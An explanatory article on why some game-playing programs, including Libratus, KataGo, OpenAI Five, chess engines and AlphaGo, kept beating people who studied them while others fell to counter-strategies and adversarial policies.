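# Why some game-playing AIs stayed dominant after human opponents adapted and others were exploited

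## Three kinds of game program and how people try to beat them

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at checkers, chess, Go, two-player poker and the video game Dota 2. But a match of a few games shows only how a program performs against people with little experience playing against it. Some programs keep winning even after strong players have had the time and access to study them, which is called lasting dominance. Others lose to a counter-strategy, which is a way of playing chosen to exploit one particular opponent and may be weak against others.

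In January 2017, four professional poker players played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Libratus, a program by Brown and Sandholm (2017) of Carnegie Mellon University. Each night they reviewed the day's play to look for weaknesses in the program. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* reported that they found no strategy that won consistently. They lost by 147 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 1,000 hands.

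KataGo, an open-source Go engine, plays far better than any professional. Yet Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server. Pelrine had no computer help during the games, but had learned the method from the game records of another program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained that program only to beat KataGo and described it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

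### Basic terms

A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that maps what a player observes to a move or to probabilities over moves. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) defines the policy as a function of the whole history of observations, because a Dota player sees only part of the map at any moment and has to remember the rest. Many programs also compute a value estimate, which is a number for how likely a player is to win from the current position.

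In KataGo, one network produces both the policy and the value estimate, and they improve together through self-play, in which a program learns from games against current or earlier copies of itself. At each turn of a training game, KataGo runs a search that starts from the network's suggestions and usually finds a better move. Training then shifts the policy toward the search's choice and the value estimate toward the actual result of the game, and the improved network makes later searches better. But the training games contain only positions that the program and its copies reach, so the network gets no practice in answering a way of playing that no copy ever uses.

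Search during play means examining possible continuations before choosing a move. Go engines use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of future positions one at a time. From the current position, the program follows moves that look promising or that it has tried little until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. It evaluates that position with the network and passes the result back up the tree. Each pass counts as one visit, and search effort in Go is usually measured in visits per move.

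Chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which both players know the exact state of the game. Poker has hidden information, and this changes what good play is. Brown and Sandholm give the example of bluffing. A competitive player must bluff sometimes but not always, so the value of a bet depends on how often the player makes it. A poker program also cannot work out one part of a hand separately from the rest, because the right play there may depend on what it would have done in situations that never arose.

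All these games are zero-sum when two sides play them, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a fixed opposing strategy. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, neither can gain by changing alone, and the pair forms a Nash equilibrium. A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent earns by playing a best response to it than the opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly. It measures how far the strategy is from equilibrium play.

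A program can beat a strong player without being strong itself. In rock, paper, scissors, each move beats one of the others and loses to the other, a pattern called non-transitivity. Go has a similar cycle at the top level. Wang and colleagues' attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals in normal play, but Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat the attacking program. A policy like the attacking program's, trained only to beat one fixed program and often weak against everyone else, is called an adversarial policy.

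A frozen program is one whose weights and settings do not change while opponents study it. It may still vary its moves, since a fixed policy can choose randomly among several with set probabilities. An updated program changes between games or days. Libratus changed every night of its match, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how engineers repeatedly changed a one-on-one Dota bot during one tournament week.

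### What each kind computes, and when

Search engines, the kind of program that dominates chess and Go, prepare a way of judging positions before the match and look ahead during it. Training KataGo's strongest network of 2022 took more than 15,000 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimate that this network plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players without search. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than any human. More search takes longer, and ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

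A second family approximates an equilibrium. Its designers want a strategy that no opponent can beat by much, and the program does most of its computing before the match. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to go through even once, so Brown and Sandholm first shrank the game by grouping similar bet sizes and, in the later rounds, similar hands. Libratus then played the smaller game against itself. For every decision, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than its average choice, and it played actions with higher regret more often. Its average strategy over all the simulated hands moved toward an equilibrium of the smaller game. Brown and Sandholm call the result the blueprint.

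Libratus followed the blueprint in the early betting rounds. From the third round on, it solved a more detailed version of the rest of the hand in real time. It did so under a constraint meant to leave the opponent no better off than against the blueprint, whatever cards the opponent held. Other equilibrium methods handle even larger games. Wang and colleagues give the example of Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, whose tree of possible games is 10^175 times the size of Go's.

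Search-free learned policies do nearly all their computation during training. OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, trained for ten months and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota against itself, according to OpenAI (2019). It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones. During a match, the network takes in about 16,000 numbers for each hero on every fourth frame, seven or eight times a second, and returns an action. It does this roughly 20,000 times a game without simulating what might happen next. The network has a memory of the game so far, but it has to respond to an unfamiliar tactic using weights fixed during training. Looking ahead would also be hard in Dota because OpenAI Five chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at a typical step, compared with around 250 legal moves for a Go player.

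Real systems mix these methods. Libratus uses search to solve the later part of each hand as it plays. Go engines learn by self-play, as OpenAI Five did, and KataGo can play from its learned policy alone, with search switched off. This lets researchers test the same network against the same attack with different amounts of search.

### How a human adapts

A player who wants to beat a particular program watches it play, guesses at a weakness, tests the guess in games, practices whatever worked until it works reliably, and teaches it to other players. The program's designers or circumstances can block any of these steps.

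Learning to beat a program by watching games requires records of those games. Aupperlee reported in *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* that the four poker professionals spent hours every night going over the hands they had played. Pelrine had the adversarial policy's game records, which showed the winning method many times.

The hard part seems to be forming the right hypothesis about a program's weakness. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness that Pelrine later used. Wang's team found it with an attacking program. They had a copy of KataGo, could run its network on any position, and let the program play against the copy for as long as they could afford, which took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The poker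 professionals had no comparable access. They faced Libratus only during playing hours, and Sandholm disclosed its methods only after the match, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

Players have to test an idea over a number of games, and they need more games when luck plays a larger part. In poker, good cards can make a bad idea win for an evening. Dong Kim, one of the four, told Aupperlee that some of the weaknesses they thought they had found were never real. The search goes faster with less luck and more players. At a public event in 2017, OpenAI let visitors try anything against its one-on-one bot. Over more than 1,000 games, they found three kinds of exploit that worked. One was to lead a line of computer-controlled creatures around the map until the bot's tower fell.

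Repeating a winning tactic depends on the program staying the same. OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days in April 2019 with its learning switched off, so every team played the same version. Teams could therefore reuse the patterns that had worked, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* noted. The first human win took 459 games. After that, one team won ten, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Practice matters even when the method is public. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* observed that most people use the Go exploit much less reliably than the adversarial policy does until they learn how to keep each bot from accidentally spoiling it. Libratus made repetition difficult by changing overnight and, within a day, shifting its bet sizes in the later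 rounds by a random amount of up to 8% from hand to hand.

Players divide this work by sharing what they find. The professionals pooled their notes daily, and Dota players jointly catalogued OpenAI Five's weaknesses. The Go method spread furthest, because it works on more than one program. People other than its discoverers have used it against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. A player can therefore work out an attack on an engine that anyone can download, then try it on one that only its developer can inspect.

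### Four candidate explanations

Four explanations could show why some programs withstood this process, and each implies something that could turn out to be false.

One possible explanation is that search protects programs. A program that examines continuations may find the answer to a counter-strategy during a game, even if nothing like it came up in training. If this explanation is right, the same program should lose less often to the same attack as its visits increase, and programs without search should be the easiest to exploit. A Go engine with unlimited search would never make a mistake, so the dispute is over whether a practical amount is enough.

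The equilibrium explanation rests on a theorem that, in a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes each side equally often cannot lose on average to anyone. Programs close to equilibrium should therefore resist every counter-strategy, including those that nobody has tried yet. Brown and Sandholm could check this in scaled-down versions of poker, where they calculated exploitability exactly. Go is too large for that calculation, so researchers instead train an attacker and see how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so a successful attack proves that a program is exploitable, but a failed one may just have been a poor attack.

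Coverage is the share of possible positions and opposing strategies that a program met in training. If gaps in coverage cause defeats, winning counter-strategies should lead to positions that were rare in training, and more varied training should make such strategies harder to find. Defeats in positions that were common in training would count against this explanation. Some early evidence supports it. The Dota professional Pajkatt beat OpenAI's one-on-one bot by buying a magic wand unusually early, a purchase the bot had never faced, and OpenAI then added it to the training games. Wang and colleagues conjecture a similar cause for one of their attacks on KataGo, because the games it produced looked very different from self-play.

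The last possible explanation is that a program stays ahead because people or automatic procedures repair it faster than opponents can exploit it. Jimmy Chou, another of the four professionals, told Spice and Allen (2017), in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, that every weakness they found was gone the next day, and Sandholm said that the system patched the three most important holes each night. If updating was decisive, the same professionals should have made headway against a version of Libratus that was not being updated, but nobody ran that match. Research on KataGo casts doubt on this explanation because attackers can update too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses for KataGo and found that some stopped the known attacks but none withstood new attacks trained against the defended program.

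These explanations can all be partly true, and they are hard to separate using the few cases on record. Libratus played a game with hidden cards, searched, approximated an equilibrium and changed every night, against four people who had 20 days and no copy of it. KataGo plays a game of perfect information, and the team that broke it could train against a frozen copy for months. OpenAI Five faced thousands of teams, but only for four days and with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Any two of these cases differ in the game, the method and the attackers' access, so comparing them does little to isolate a cause. Comparisons within one program, such as KataGo with few visits and with many, or before and after retraining, do this much better, though each covers a single game.

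## Search during play and the decline of anti-computer chess

A program that searches can answer a move that never came up in its training by generating the legal replies from the rules, looking at where they lead and comparing the resulting positions. Chess is a good test of how far this protects a program, because strong players have been looking for ways around it for about fifty years.

### How search corrects a first impression

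Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 0.7 after move A and 0.6 after move B. Without search, it plays A. But one of the opponent's replies to A wins a piece and leaves the program with a 0.2 chance, while the worst reply to B still leaves it with 0.6. A program that looks one reply further plays B. It can do this even if the winning reply to A never appeared in its training, as long as it generates that reply and gives a low value to the position with the piece gone.

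Minimax extends this to any depth. The program builds the tree of moves and replies down to a chosen depth, evaluates the positions at the bottom and works back up. Each position above the bottom gets the highest value among the positions one move later if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. In the example, A is worth 0.2 and B 0.6.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight half-moves ahead (four by each side) means evaluating roughly 2.3 trillion positions. Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with far fewer. The program keeps two numbers: alpha, the best value it has guaranteed so far, and beta, the lowest value to which the opponent can already hold it. If the program examines move B first and finds that it guarantees 0.6, alpha is 0.6. If it then examines move A and finds a reply that holds it to 0.2, it can skip the other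 replies to A, because A is already worse than B. It also drops a line whose value reaches beta, since the opponent would avoid that line. If the program always tries the best moves first, the same search takes about 3 million positions. Deep Blue, Rybka and Stockfish all used versions of this method.

Monte Carlo tree search, the method of Go engines, spends its effort unevenly and puts most of its visits into the moves that look best so far. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, uses it too. Each visit has four steps:

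1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each turn until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the network estimates the position's value and gives a probability to each legal move there.
4. Backup: the program adds the new value to the running average of every move on the path, counting 0.7 for one side as 0.3 for the other.

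The score in the first step usually comes from a formula called PUCT, short for "predictor plus upper confidence bound applied to trees":

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is a position and a is a move in it. Q(s, a) is the average value of the visits through the move, from the point of view of the player making it. P(s, a) is the probability that the network's policy gives the move. N(s, a) is the number of visits through that move, and N(s) is the number through all the moves at s. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second part of the formula is large for moves with a high policy probability and few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visits increase.

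In the example, c is 1 and the policy gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. After nine visits, six have gone through A and three through B. Four of A's visits returned 0.7, but the last two reached the strong reply and returned 0.2, so A's average is 0.53. B's average is 0.6. A scores 0.53 + 0.6 × 3/7, or 0.79, and B scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 3/4, or 0.90, so the next visit goes to B. The program also uses this formula to pick the opponent's replies, from the opponent's side, so later visits through A keep returning to the strong reply and A's average falls toward 0.2. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

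Even a very short search can catch a mistake. In 2018 the grandmaster Andrew Tang played an early version of Leela without a handicap and scored 4 points in 44 games, with one win and six draws. Lichess estimated in *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* that a quarter of a second of search would have prevented one of the engine's blunders.

### Where search fails

A search that stops after eight half-moves misses a loss that comes on the tenth. The program may also worsen its position by delaying a loss it can't prevent. If giving up a pawn postpones the loss of a rook by two half-moves, the rook's loss moves past the end of the search and the evaluation counts only the missing pawn. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. Engines reduce it by searching captures and other forcing moves further than quiet ones, but this does little against a slow plan made up entirely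 of quiet moves.

Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed depth, but it can overlook a strong move if the policy gives that move a very low probability, as AlphaGo did in its fourth game against Lee Sedol.

More search also fails to help when the evaluation is wrong in the same direction in every position the search can reach after a certain move. Averaging or comparing more of these evaluations leaves the error in place. The search has to go deep enough for the damage to show up in the evaluation, and the cyclic attack on KataGo works largely because the engine's search does not get that deep in time.

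The standard chess example is the fortress, a position that the stronger side cannot break, such as one where an extra rook has no way past a locked chain of pawns. An evaluation that counts material gives the side with the rook the same large advantage now as it does ten or thirty moves later, so searching deeper does not alone reveal that the game is a draw. Engines differ in how well they judge such positions. *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, an account of a championship final between engines, credits Leela with a "subtle appreciation of fortresses" and finds Stockfish's defense inadequate in many of the games.

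All of this applies to games of perfect information. Poker programs need a different kind of search.

### Playing against the machine, 1978 to 2014

Anti-computer chess tries to exploit these limits. The player locks the pawns, avoids tactics and prepares a slow attack that succeeds only beyond the engine's search horizon. The player may also choose odd opening moves to avoid the engine's stored openings. Much of this would be second-rate play against a strong human.

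David Levy, a Scottish international master (the title below grandmaster), used anti-computer chess to win a well-known bet. In 1978 he beat Chess 4.7, the best program of the time, by 3½ to 1½, following a policy of doing nothing but doing it well. He tried again in 1989 against Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, and lost all four games.

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost the first game of his 1996 match against IBM's Deep Blue but won the match 4–2. In the last game he restricted the program's pieces until several had no useful moves. IBM's 1997 machine was about twice as fast, examined up to 200 million positions a second, and evaluated positions better. Joel Benjamin was the team's official grandmaster consultant (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). Kasparov again played to confuse the computer and opened the third game by moving a pawn one square, a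 rare first move. He lost the match 3½–2½. Deep Blue won the second game in a closed position, where Kasparov expected a computer to play aimlessly. It passed up a chance to win pawns and instead kept his pieces restricted.

Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov is weak evidence of lasting dominance. The match lasted six games, IBM could change the program between games, and Kasparov had no recent games by the new version to study. IBM then retired the machine. Anti-computer chess continued to work against commercial engines. Vladimir Kramnik drew a 2002 match with Deep Fritz 4–4, trading queens early in several games, and in 2003 Kasparov beat X3D Fritz in a completely blocked position where the engine shuffled its pieces back and forth.

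Kramnik's second match with Deep Fritz, in 2006, is a better test. He was world champion, he received a copy of the program more than a month before the match, and its makers could change little except its opening book once play began. He still lost 4–2, with four draws and no wins. Deep Fritz examined about 8 million positions a second, far fewer than Deep Blue, but it spent less of its search on bad moves and evaluated positions better. The score somewhat overstates the engine's advantage. Kramnik lost one game by overlooking a checkmate in one move in a roughly level position, and lost the last while taking risks to save the match.

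Anti-computer play worked a little longer at fast time controls. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the strongest engine, in online games with three minutes per player. In one 271-move game, he sacrificed material to lock the position into a fortress and then waited. Chess is drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka's evaluation, which was wrong throughout the subtree, still put its position well above a draw, so it made concessions to keep the game going, and Nakamura used them to win. In 2014 Nakamura failed to win any of four games against Stockfish, although he had Rybka's advice in two of them and an extra pawn in the other two.

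By then developers had worked on both weaknesses that anti-computer players relied on, limited search depth and flawed evaluation. Better pruning let engines search deeper, so their searches covered more slow plans. Evaluation improved first through tuning on very many games and later through neural networks, which Leela used from the start and Stockfish adopted in 2020. Because depth and evaluation improved together, the match history cannot show which mattered more. It also cannot separate the effect of search during play from that of developers' repairs, since each generation of players faced new engines.

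### Handicap games since 2024

According to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), even matches between people and engines have been too one-sided to interest players or spectators for over 20 years. Handicap matches are still competitive. The engine gives "odds" by starting without one of its pieces, and the size of the handicap at which people break even measures how far ahead it is. Most recent odds games are against versions of Leela that anyone can challenge on the website Lichess. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs several of them on home computers. A time control written as 3+2 gives each player three minutes, plus two seconds added per move.

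Before the first of the big matches, in March 2024, David Navara played through more than 250 games by hand and settled on a few principles (Sadler, 2024, *GM David Navara*). He would keep his king safe, trade queens when he could, keep positions simple and quiet, avoid weaknesses and watch the clock. He won the match 7–3 with an extra knight.

Navara's opponent was an ordinary Leela network with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume a weaker opponent and keep the position tense. Its developers then trained a network specifically for odds games, using games against an engine that imitates strong human play. The results changed immediately, with Aleksandr Lenderman winning only two of 18 games despite having 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move. Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, won one game and lost six, all with three minutes plus two seconds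 a move.

Human players did better with more time. Benjamin, who had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue, played eight games in January 2025 with an hour on his clock while Leela moved in a second or two. He won the first two games, lost one and drew the rest, a result Blass (2025) discussed with Kaufman in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Within a day of that match, Fabiano Caruana, ranked second in the world, played nine games at 3+2 and managed only one draw.

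Nakamura also tried knight odds at 3+2 and lost 13 of 16 games (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Other players from the world's top fifty had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win. An extra rook then made less difference than Nakamura expected (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat a version that gives up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won the prize (Leela Chess Zero, 2026, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*).

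| Date | Player | Leela's handicap | Time control | Result for the player | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara | Knight | 5+3, then 3+2 and 3+1 | 6 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses | Sadler |
| 2024 | Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 2 wins, 2 draws, 14 losses | Marcogio9 |
| December 2024 | Liang | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 1 win, 7 draws, 6 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
| January 2025 | Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 2 wins, 5 draws, 1 loss | Blass |
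| January 2025 | Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 1 draw, 8 losses | Blass |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 1 win, 2 draws, 13 losses | Kaufman |
| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 2 wins, 5 draws, 7 losses | Kaufman |
| March 2026 | Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | Won 20–14 | Leela Chess Zero |

Most of these games are very fast, and Christopher Whittington, a veteran chess programmer, doubts that they prove anything. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), he argued that people blunder too easily at such speeds and asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman agreed that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but said that titled players rarely agree to play them for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in them.

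The best evidence on slow games comes from a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, where people had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move and Leela started without a rook against most of them. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) lists 18 wins for the engine, eight draws and five losses at rook odds. The field included masters but no grandmasters. Leela played at the level of someone rated 2321, compared with 2909 in blitz at the same odds against top-fifty grandmasters. Kaufman estimates that Leela would be evenly matched in slow chess against a player rated about 2400 with an extra rook, or about 2600 with an extra knight. The human winners had to play almost perfectly, and all scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's.

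Closed positions now often favor the engine. In the queen-for-knight games, Leela often played for a blocked position where its opponent could not see how to make progress without giving material back. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how a Dutch club player eventually beat the knight-odds bot with a 250-year-old gambit, an opening that gives up material for activity.

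Deeper search can make these bots worse. In the thread on the Benjamin match, Kaufman (2025) explained that each handicap has a best amount of search, about 20,000 positions per move for knight odds and only 800 for queen odds. Beyond that point, the engine finds a refutation for every move and plays the one that would hold out longest against a perfect opponent. A shallower search does not rule out moves that a person is likely to answer wrongly. Searching for the best reply is a poor way to exploit an opponent, although it makes an engine hard to exploit. The handicap bots are a counter-strategy to human play, trained against imitations of it.

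### Whether practice helped

Xiong is the clearest case of improvement. He had a losing score on his first day at queen-for-knight odds but finished with a winning one, and he credited the improvement to the many one-minute games he had played earlier against the bot that gives a full queen. Nakamura won both of his rook-odds games near the end of the match, but at knight odds he won his first game and none of the next 15.

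Results over larger numbers of games are less encouraging. Anthony Wirig played 169 fast games at knight odds without a win, a forum member told Restrepo (2025) and Kaufman (2024) in the thread where Kaufman had announced Benjamin's match. Blass found that another international master had won two of his last 177 games, most of them at 3+2, and lost 169. Benjamin practiced for weeks before his match. His record at 10+3 was one win, 14 draws and 62 losses, and Blass told Kaufman that Benjamin's results were slightly worse in 2025 than before. Benjamin then won the slow match, so the extra time probably helped him more than practice did.

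The bots also changed while people practiced. Kaufman attributed Benjamin's small decline to the opening book, from which he regularly removes lines that have done badly. He also raised the search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions after the first day of Benjamin's match, and Leela won one of the remaining five games and drew four. Kaufman acknowledged that this might have been luck. Because the networks, openings and search settings all changed, these records cannot show how much people would have improved against an unchanged program.

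One player, the Colombian amateur Pablo Restrepo, has had some success with the old blocked positions, locking the pawns and moving his king back and forth. Playing Leela at 3+2 with an extra rook, he posted three draws, the longest of 125 moves. The games do not show that Leela's evaluation went wrong, because a draw was a reasonable result for it when a rook down, and the bots often allow a repetition when they are far behind.

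By December 2025 the Leela bots had played more than a million handicap games. Nobody in these accounts found a trick that reliably beats them at knight odds in blitz. This is good evidence that the bots have no weakness people can find by playing, but weaker evidence that they have none as well hidden as KataGo's.

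## Lee Sedol's fourth game and human results in Go since

Chess engines took decades to overtake the best players, but Go programs did so less than two years after first beating a professional on the full board without a handicap. That first win came in October 2015, when AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles. Lee won the fourth, and nobody has beaten AlphaGo in an official game since. It retired in May 2017 after beating the world's top-ranked player 3–0.

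Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Black moves first, so White gets extra points, 7.5 in this match. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), announced games without a handicap, with two hours for each player and then three 60-second overtime periods.

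### What Lee planned

Lee changed his approach from game to game. In the first he made difficult moves to unsettle the program, and in the second he played safely and waited for the endgame, according to Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional. Michael Redmond, an American professional, thought Lee might have been playing unlike himself in both games to look for a weakness. Lee lost both, and when reporters asked him about AlphaGo's weaknesses, he replied that he obviously hadn't found them, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. In the third game he fought in his usual style and lost again.

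Redmond described Lee's plan for the fourth game to Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. Lee took secure territory early, let AlphaGo build a large framework (a loosely surrounded area not yet secured) in the center, and invaded at the last minute. He had been trying this since game 2 without success. Game 4 also repeated the first 11 moves of game 2, so Lee had already seen AlphaGo play this opening.

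Lee must have found the move that won the game during play, because it depended on the exact arrangement of the stones after 77 moves, which he could not have foreseen.

### Move 78

AlphaGo, playing Black, was about ten points ahead in the middle of the game, according to Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo*. Lee then wedged a white stone between two black ones near the center. Google put the chance of a person playing this move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's policy network had learned from about 30 million positions in human games, so it gave a low probability to moves that people seldom play.

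AlphaGo answered with move 79 on the center point. Hassabis wrote during the game that this was the mistake. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70% after that move and fell sharply only at move 87, according to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). The program resigned after move 180.

The wedge may not have worked against the best reply. Redmond reviewed the game with DeepMind's researchers and became convinced that it didn't. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, an online discussion among Go players, Solomon and Kirby agreed that AlphaGo should have played on the neighboring point, directly against Lee's stone. Solomon still considered the wedge Lee's best move. The right reply was hard to see, and another player noted that a professional following the game had missed it too. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo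 vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after the wedge.

AlphaGo's play then became strange. At move 87 it placed a stone near the edge that commentators could not explain, and the Korean professional Song Tae-gon said it was giving up its own territory while letting Lee expand his (Yoon (2016), in *Lee Se-dol shows AlphaGo beatable*). The physicist Mile Gu, quoted by 9to5Google, attributed such play to AlphaGo maximizing its chance of winning, so that a loss by one point counted the same as a loss by thirty. Once every sound move led to a probable loss, it chose moves that would turn the game around unless the opponent found the one correct answer. Lee kept finding it, and each attempt lost AlphaGo more points. These later moves are therefore little help in explaining why it had gone wrong at move 79.

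### How much the low probability explains

The PUCT formula shows why a search may barely examine a move like the wedge. The bonus it gives a move is proportional to P, the policy's probability for that move. Suppose that P is 0.0001, the constant c is 1.5 and the position has had 10,000 visits. These are round numbers for illustration and not AlphaGo's settings. The bonus for an unvisited move is then

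1.5 × 0.0001 × √10,000 / (1 + 0) = 0.015.

A move with a probability of 0.4 gets the same bonus as the unlikely move even after it has been visited 4,000 times. The search therefore tries the unlikely move only if its starting value is about as high as that of the moves already examined. If it starts 0.1 below the best one, the position needs about 450,000 visits before the bonus makes up the difference. Trying the move once halves its bonus. If that visit doesn't raise the move's value, the position needs about four times as many visits before the search tries the move again.

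AlphaGo had therefore probably analyzed the wedge very little before Lee played it. Programs like AlphaGo can keep the part of the search tree that follows the move their opponent plays, and one player in the online discussion suggested that AlphaGo had less earlier analysis to reuse than usual. It also took no longer than usual to reply, about a minute.

The wedge's low probability doesn't explain AlphaGo's wrong reply. After Lee played the wedge, AlphaGo searched from the resulting position, so the probability of the wedge no longer mattered. The choice of move 79 depended on the probabilities and values of Black's possible answers and of White's moves after them. A low probability also doesn't always prevent the search from finding a good move. AlphaGo's search chose move 37 in game 2, which surprised professionals, even though Google gave the same figure of 1 in 10,000 for that move.

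AlphaGo chose moves 79, 81, 83 and 85 before its estimate of its winning chances fell, so four searches in a row failed to reveal the problem. This resembles fortress positions in chess, where an engine's evaluation is wrong in every line it can reach. The same delay would occur, however, if each search had overlooked the same strong continuation for White.

DeepMind attributed the loss to gaps in AlphaGo's knowledge. David Silver, the lead researcher, said it was "hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur" because the program learned from self-play (beSUCCESS). *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (Hurley, 2025) reports that the team canceled a sightseeing trip the next day to look for a bug and found none. Lee's win was the first public sign of a fault that DeepMind already knew about but could not locate. The team had seen AlphaGo misjudge a position for tens of moves in about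 one game in five, which they called a delusion, and Silver had predicted a 4–1 result for that reason.

### The fifth game

Lee said after his win that AlphaGo had more trouble playing Black and reacted badly to unexpected positions. He nevertheless asked to take Black in the last game, because he thought a win with Black would be worth more. This gave AlphaGo White, which he considered its stronger color, and meant he could not repeat the opening of game 4.

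Lee kept the idea of taking territory early. *Renewal*, DeepMind's commentary on the game by Fan, Gu and Zhou, describes him playing the first 16 moves unusually fast, as if he had prepared them. At move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its stones die. Fan Hui checked the data and found that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had hardly changed, although the exchange looked like another blunder. The dead stones later helped AlphaGo elsewhere on the board, and its estimate rose from 56% at move 26 to over 70% at move 68 and 92% at move 144.

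Fan thinks the captured stones made Lee overconfident. At move 79, Lee retreated to safety where he would normally have pushed into the center. He never caught up and resigned after 280 moves. Lee had won once with his plan and lost when he tried to build on it. Those two games are not enough to show that he had found a repeatable counter-strategy. Lee himself said afterward that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic (2016), in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*).

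### AlphaGo Master, Ke Jie and AlphaGo Zero

Around New Year 2017, a stronger version of AlphaGo played 60 fast games online against strong human players under the name Master and won them all. Professionals studied the game records, and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, used what he had learned in his own match against AlphaGo that May. He opened the first game by taking a corner at the 3-3 point, three lines from each edge, which was rare among people but common in AlphaGo's games. He lost all three games. DeepMind announced in Google's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) that AlphaGo would play no more matches. The company published 50 games AlphaGo had played against itself and promised a tool that would show AlphaGo's analysis of positions.

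AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described later that year, learned entirely from self-play. It won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee, and a larger version of it beat Master 89–11. Silver argued in the AI Podcast's *AlphaZero and Self Play* that AlphaGo's delusions came partly from the human games and partly from its search and learning methods, and that further self-play would remove them. When a program rates a position as winning and then loses from it, the loss shows that the evaluation was wrong, and training can correct it.

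Silver accepted that correcting one error can create another. A program that stored every position in a table would still eventually reach perfect play. But Go has about 10^170 positions, so a program must rely on a network that generalizes from a tiny fraction of them. It can also correct only the mistakes its own games expose. KataGo, trained in much the same way, kept a serious weakness through years of self-play, which the cyclic attack exploits. A score of 100–0 against an earlier version therefore shows a great gain in strength, but not that every weakness is gone.

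Lee retired in 2019. He said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. His view in 2016 had been very different, although he had not played AlphaGo again since then.

### Stronger programs or fewer chances to study them

We can't tell from AlphaGo's record why humans stopped winning. Professionals played only a few official games against it, plus 60 fast games against the Master version. DeepMind never let them download it, run it on positions of their choice or test the same idea against it repeatedly. Hassabis said in 2016 that there were no firm plans to release a version. If the later versions still had a weakness like the one in game 4, professionals had little chance of finding it.

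Open engines are better evidence because professionals can train with them. KataGo has been available since 2019, but until July 2026 no professional had beaten it in an official game, even with a handicap. The engines had become too strong for people who play good Go in the ordinary way, and AI Sensei's review suggests that they also handle the position that defeated AlphaGo.

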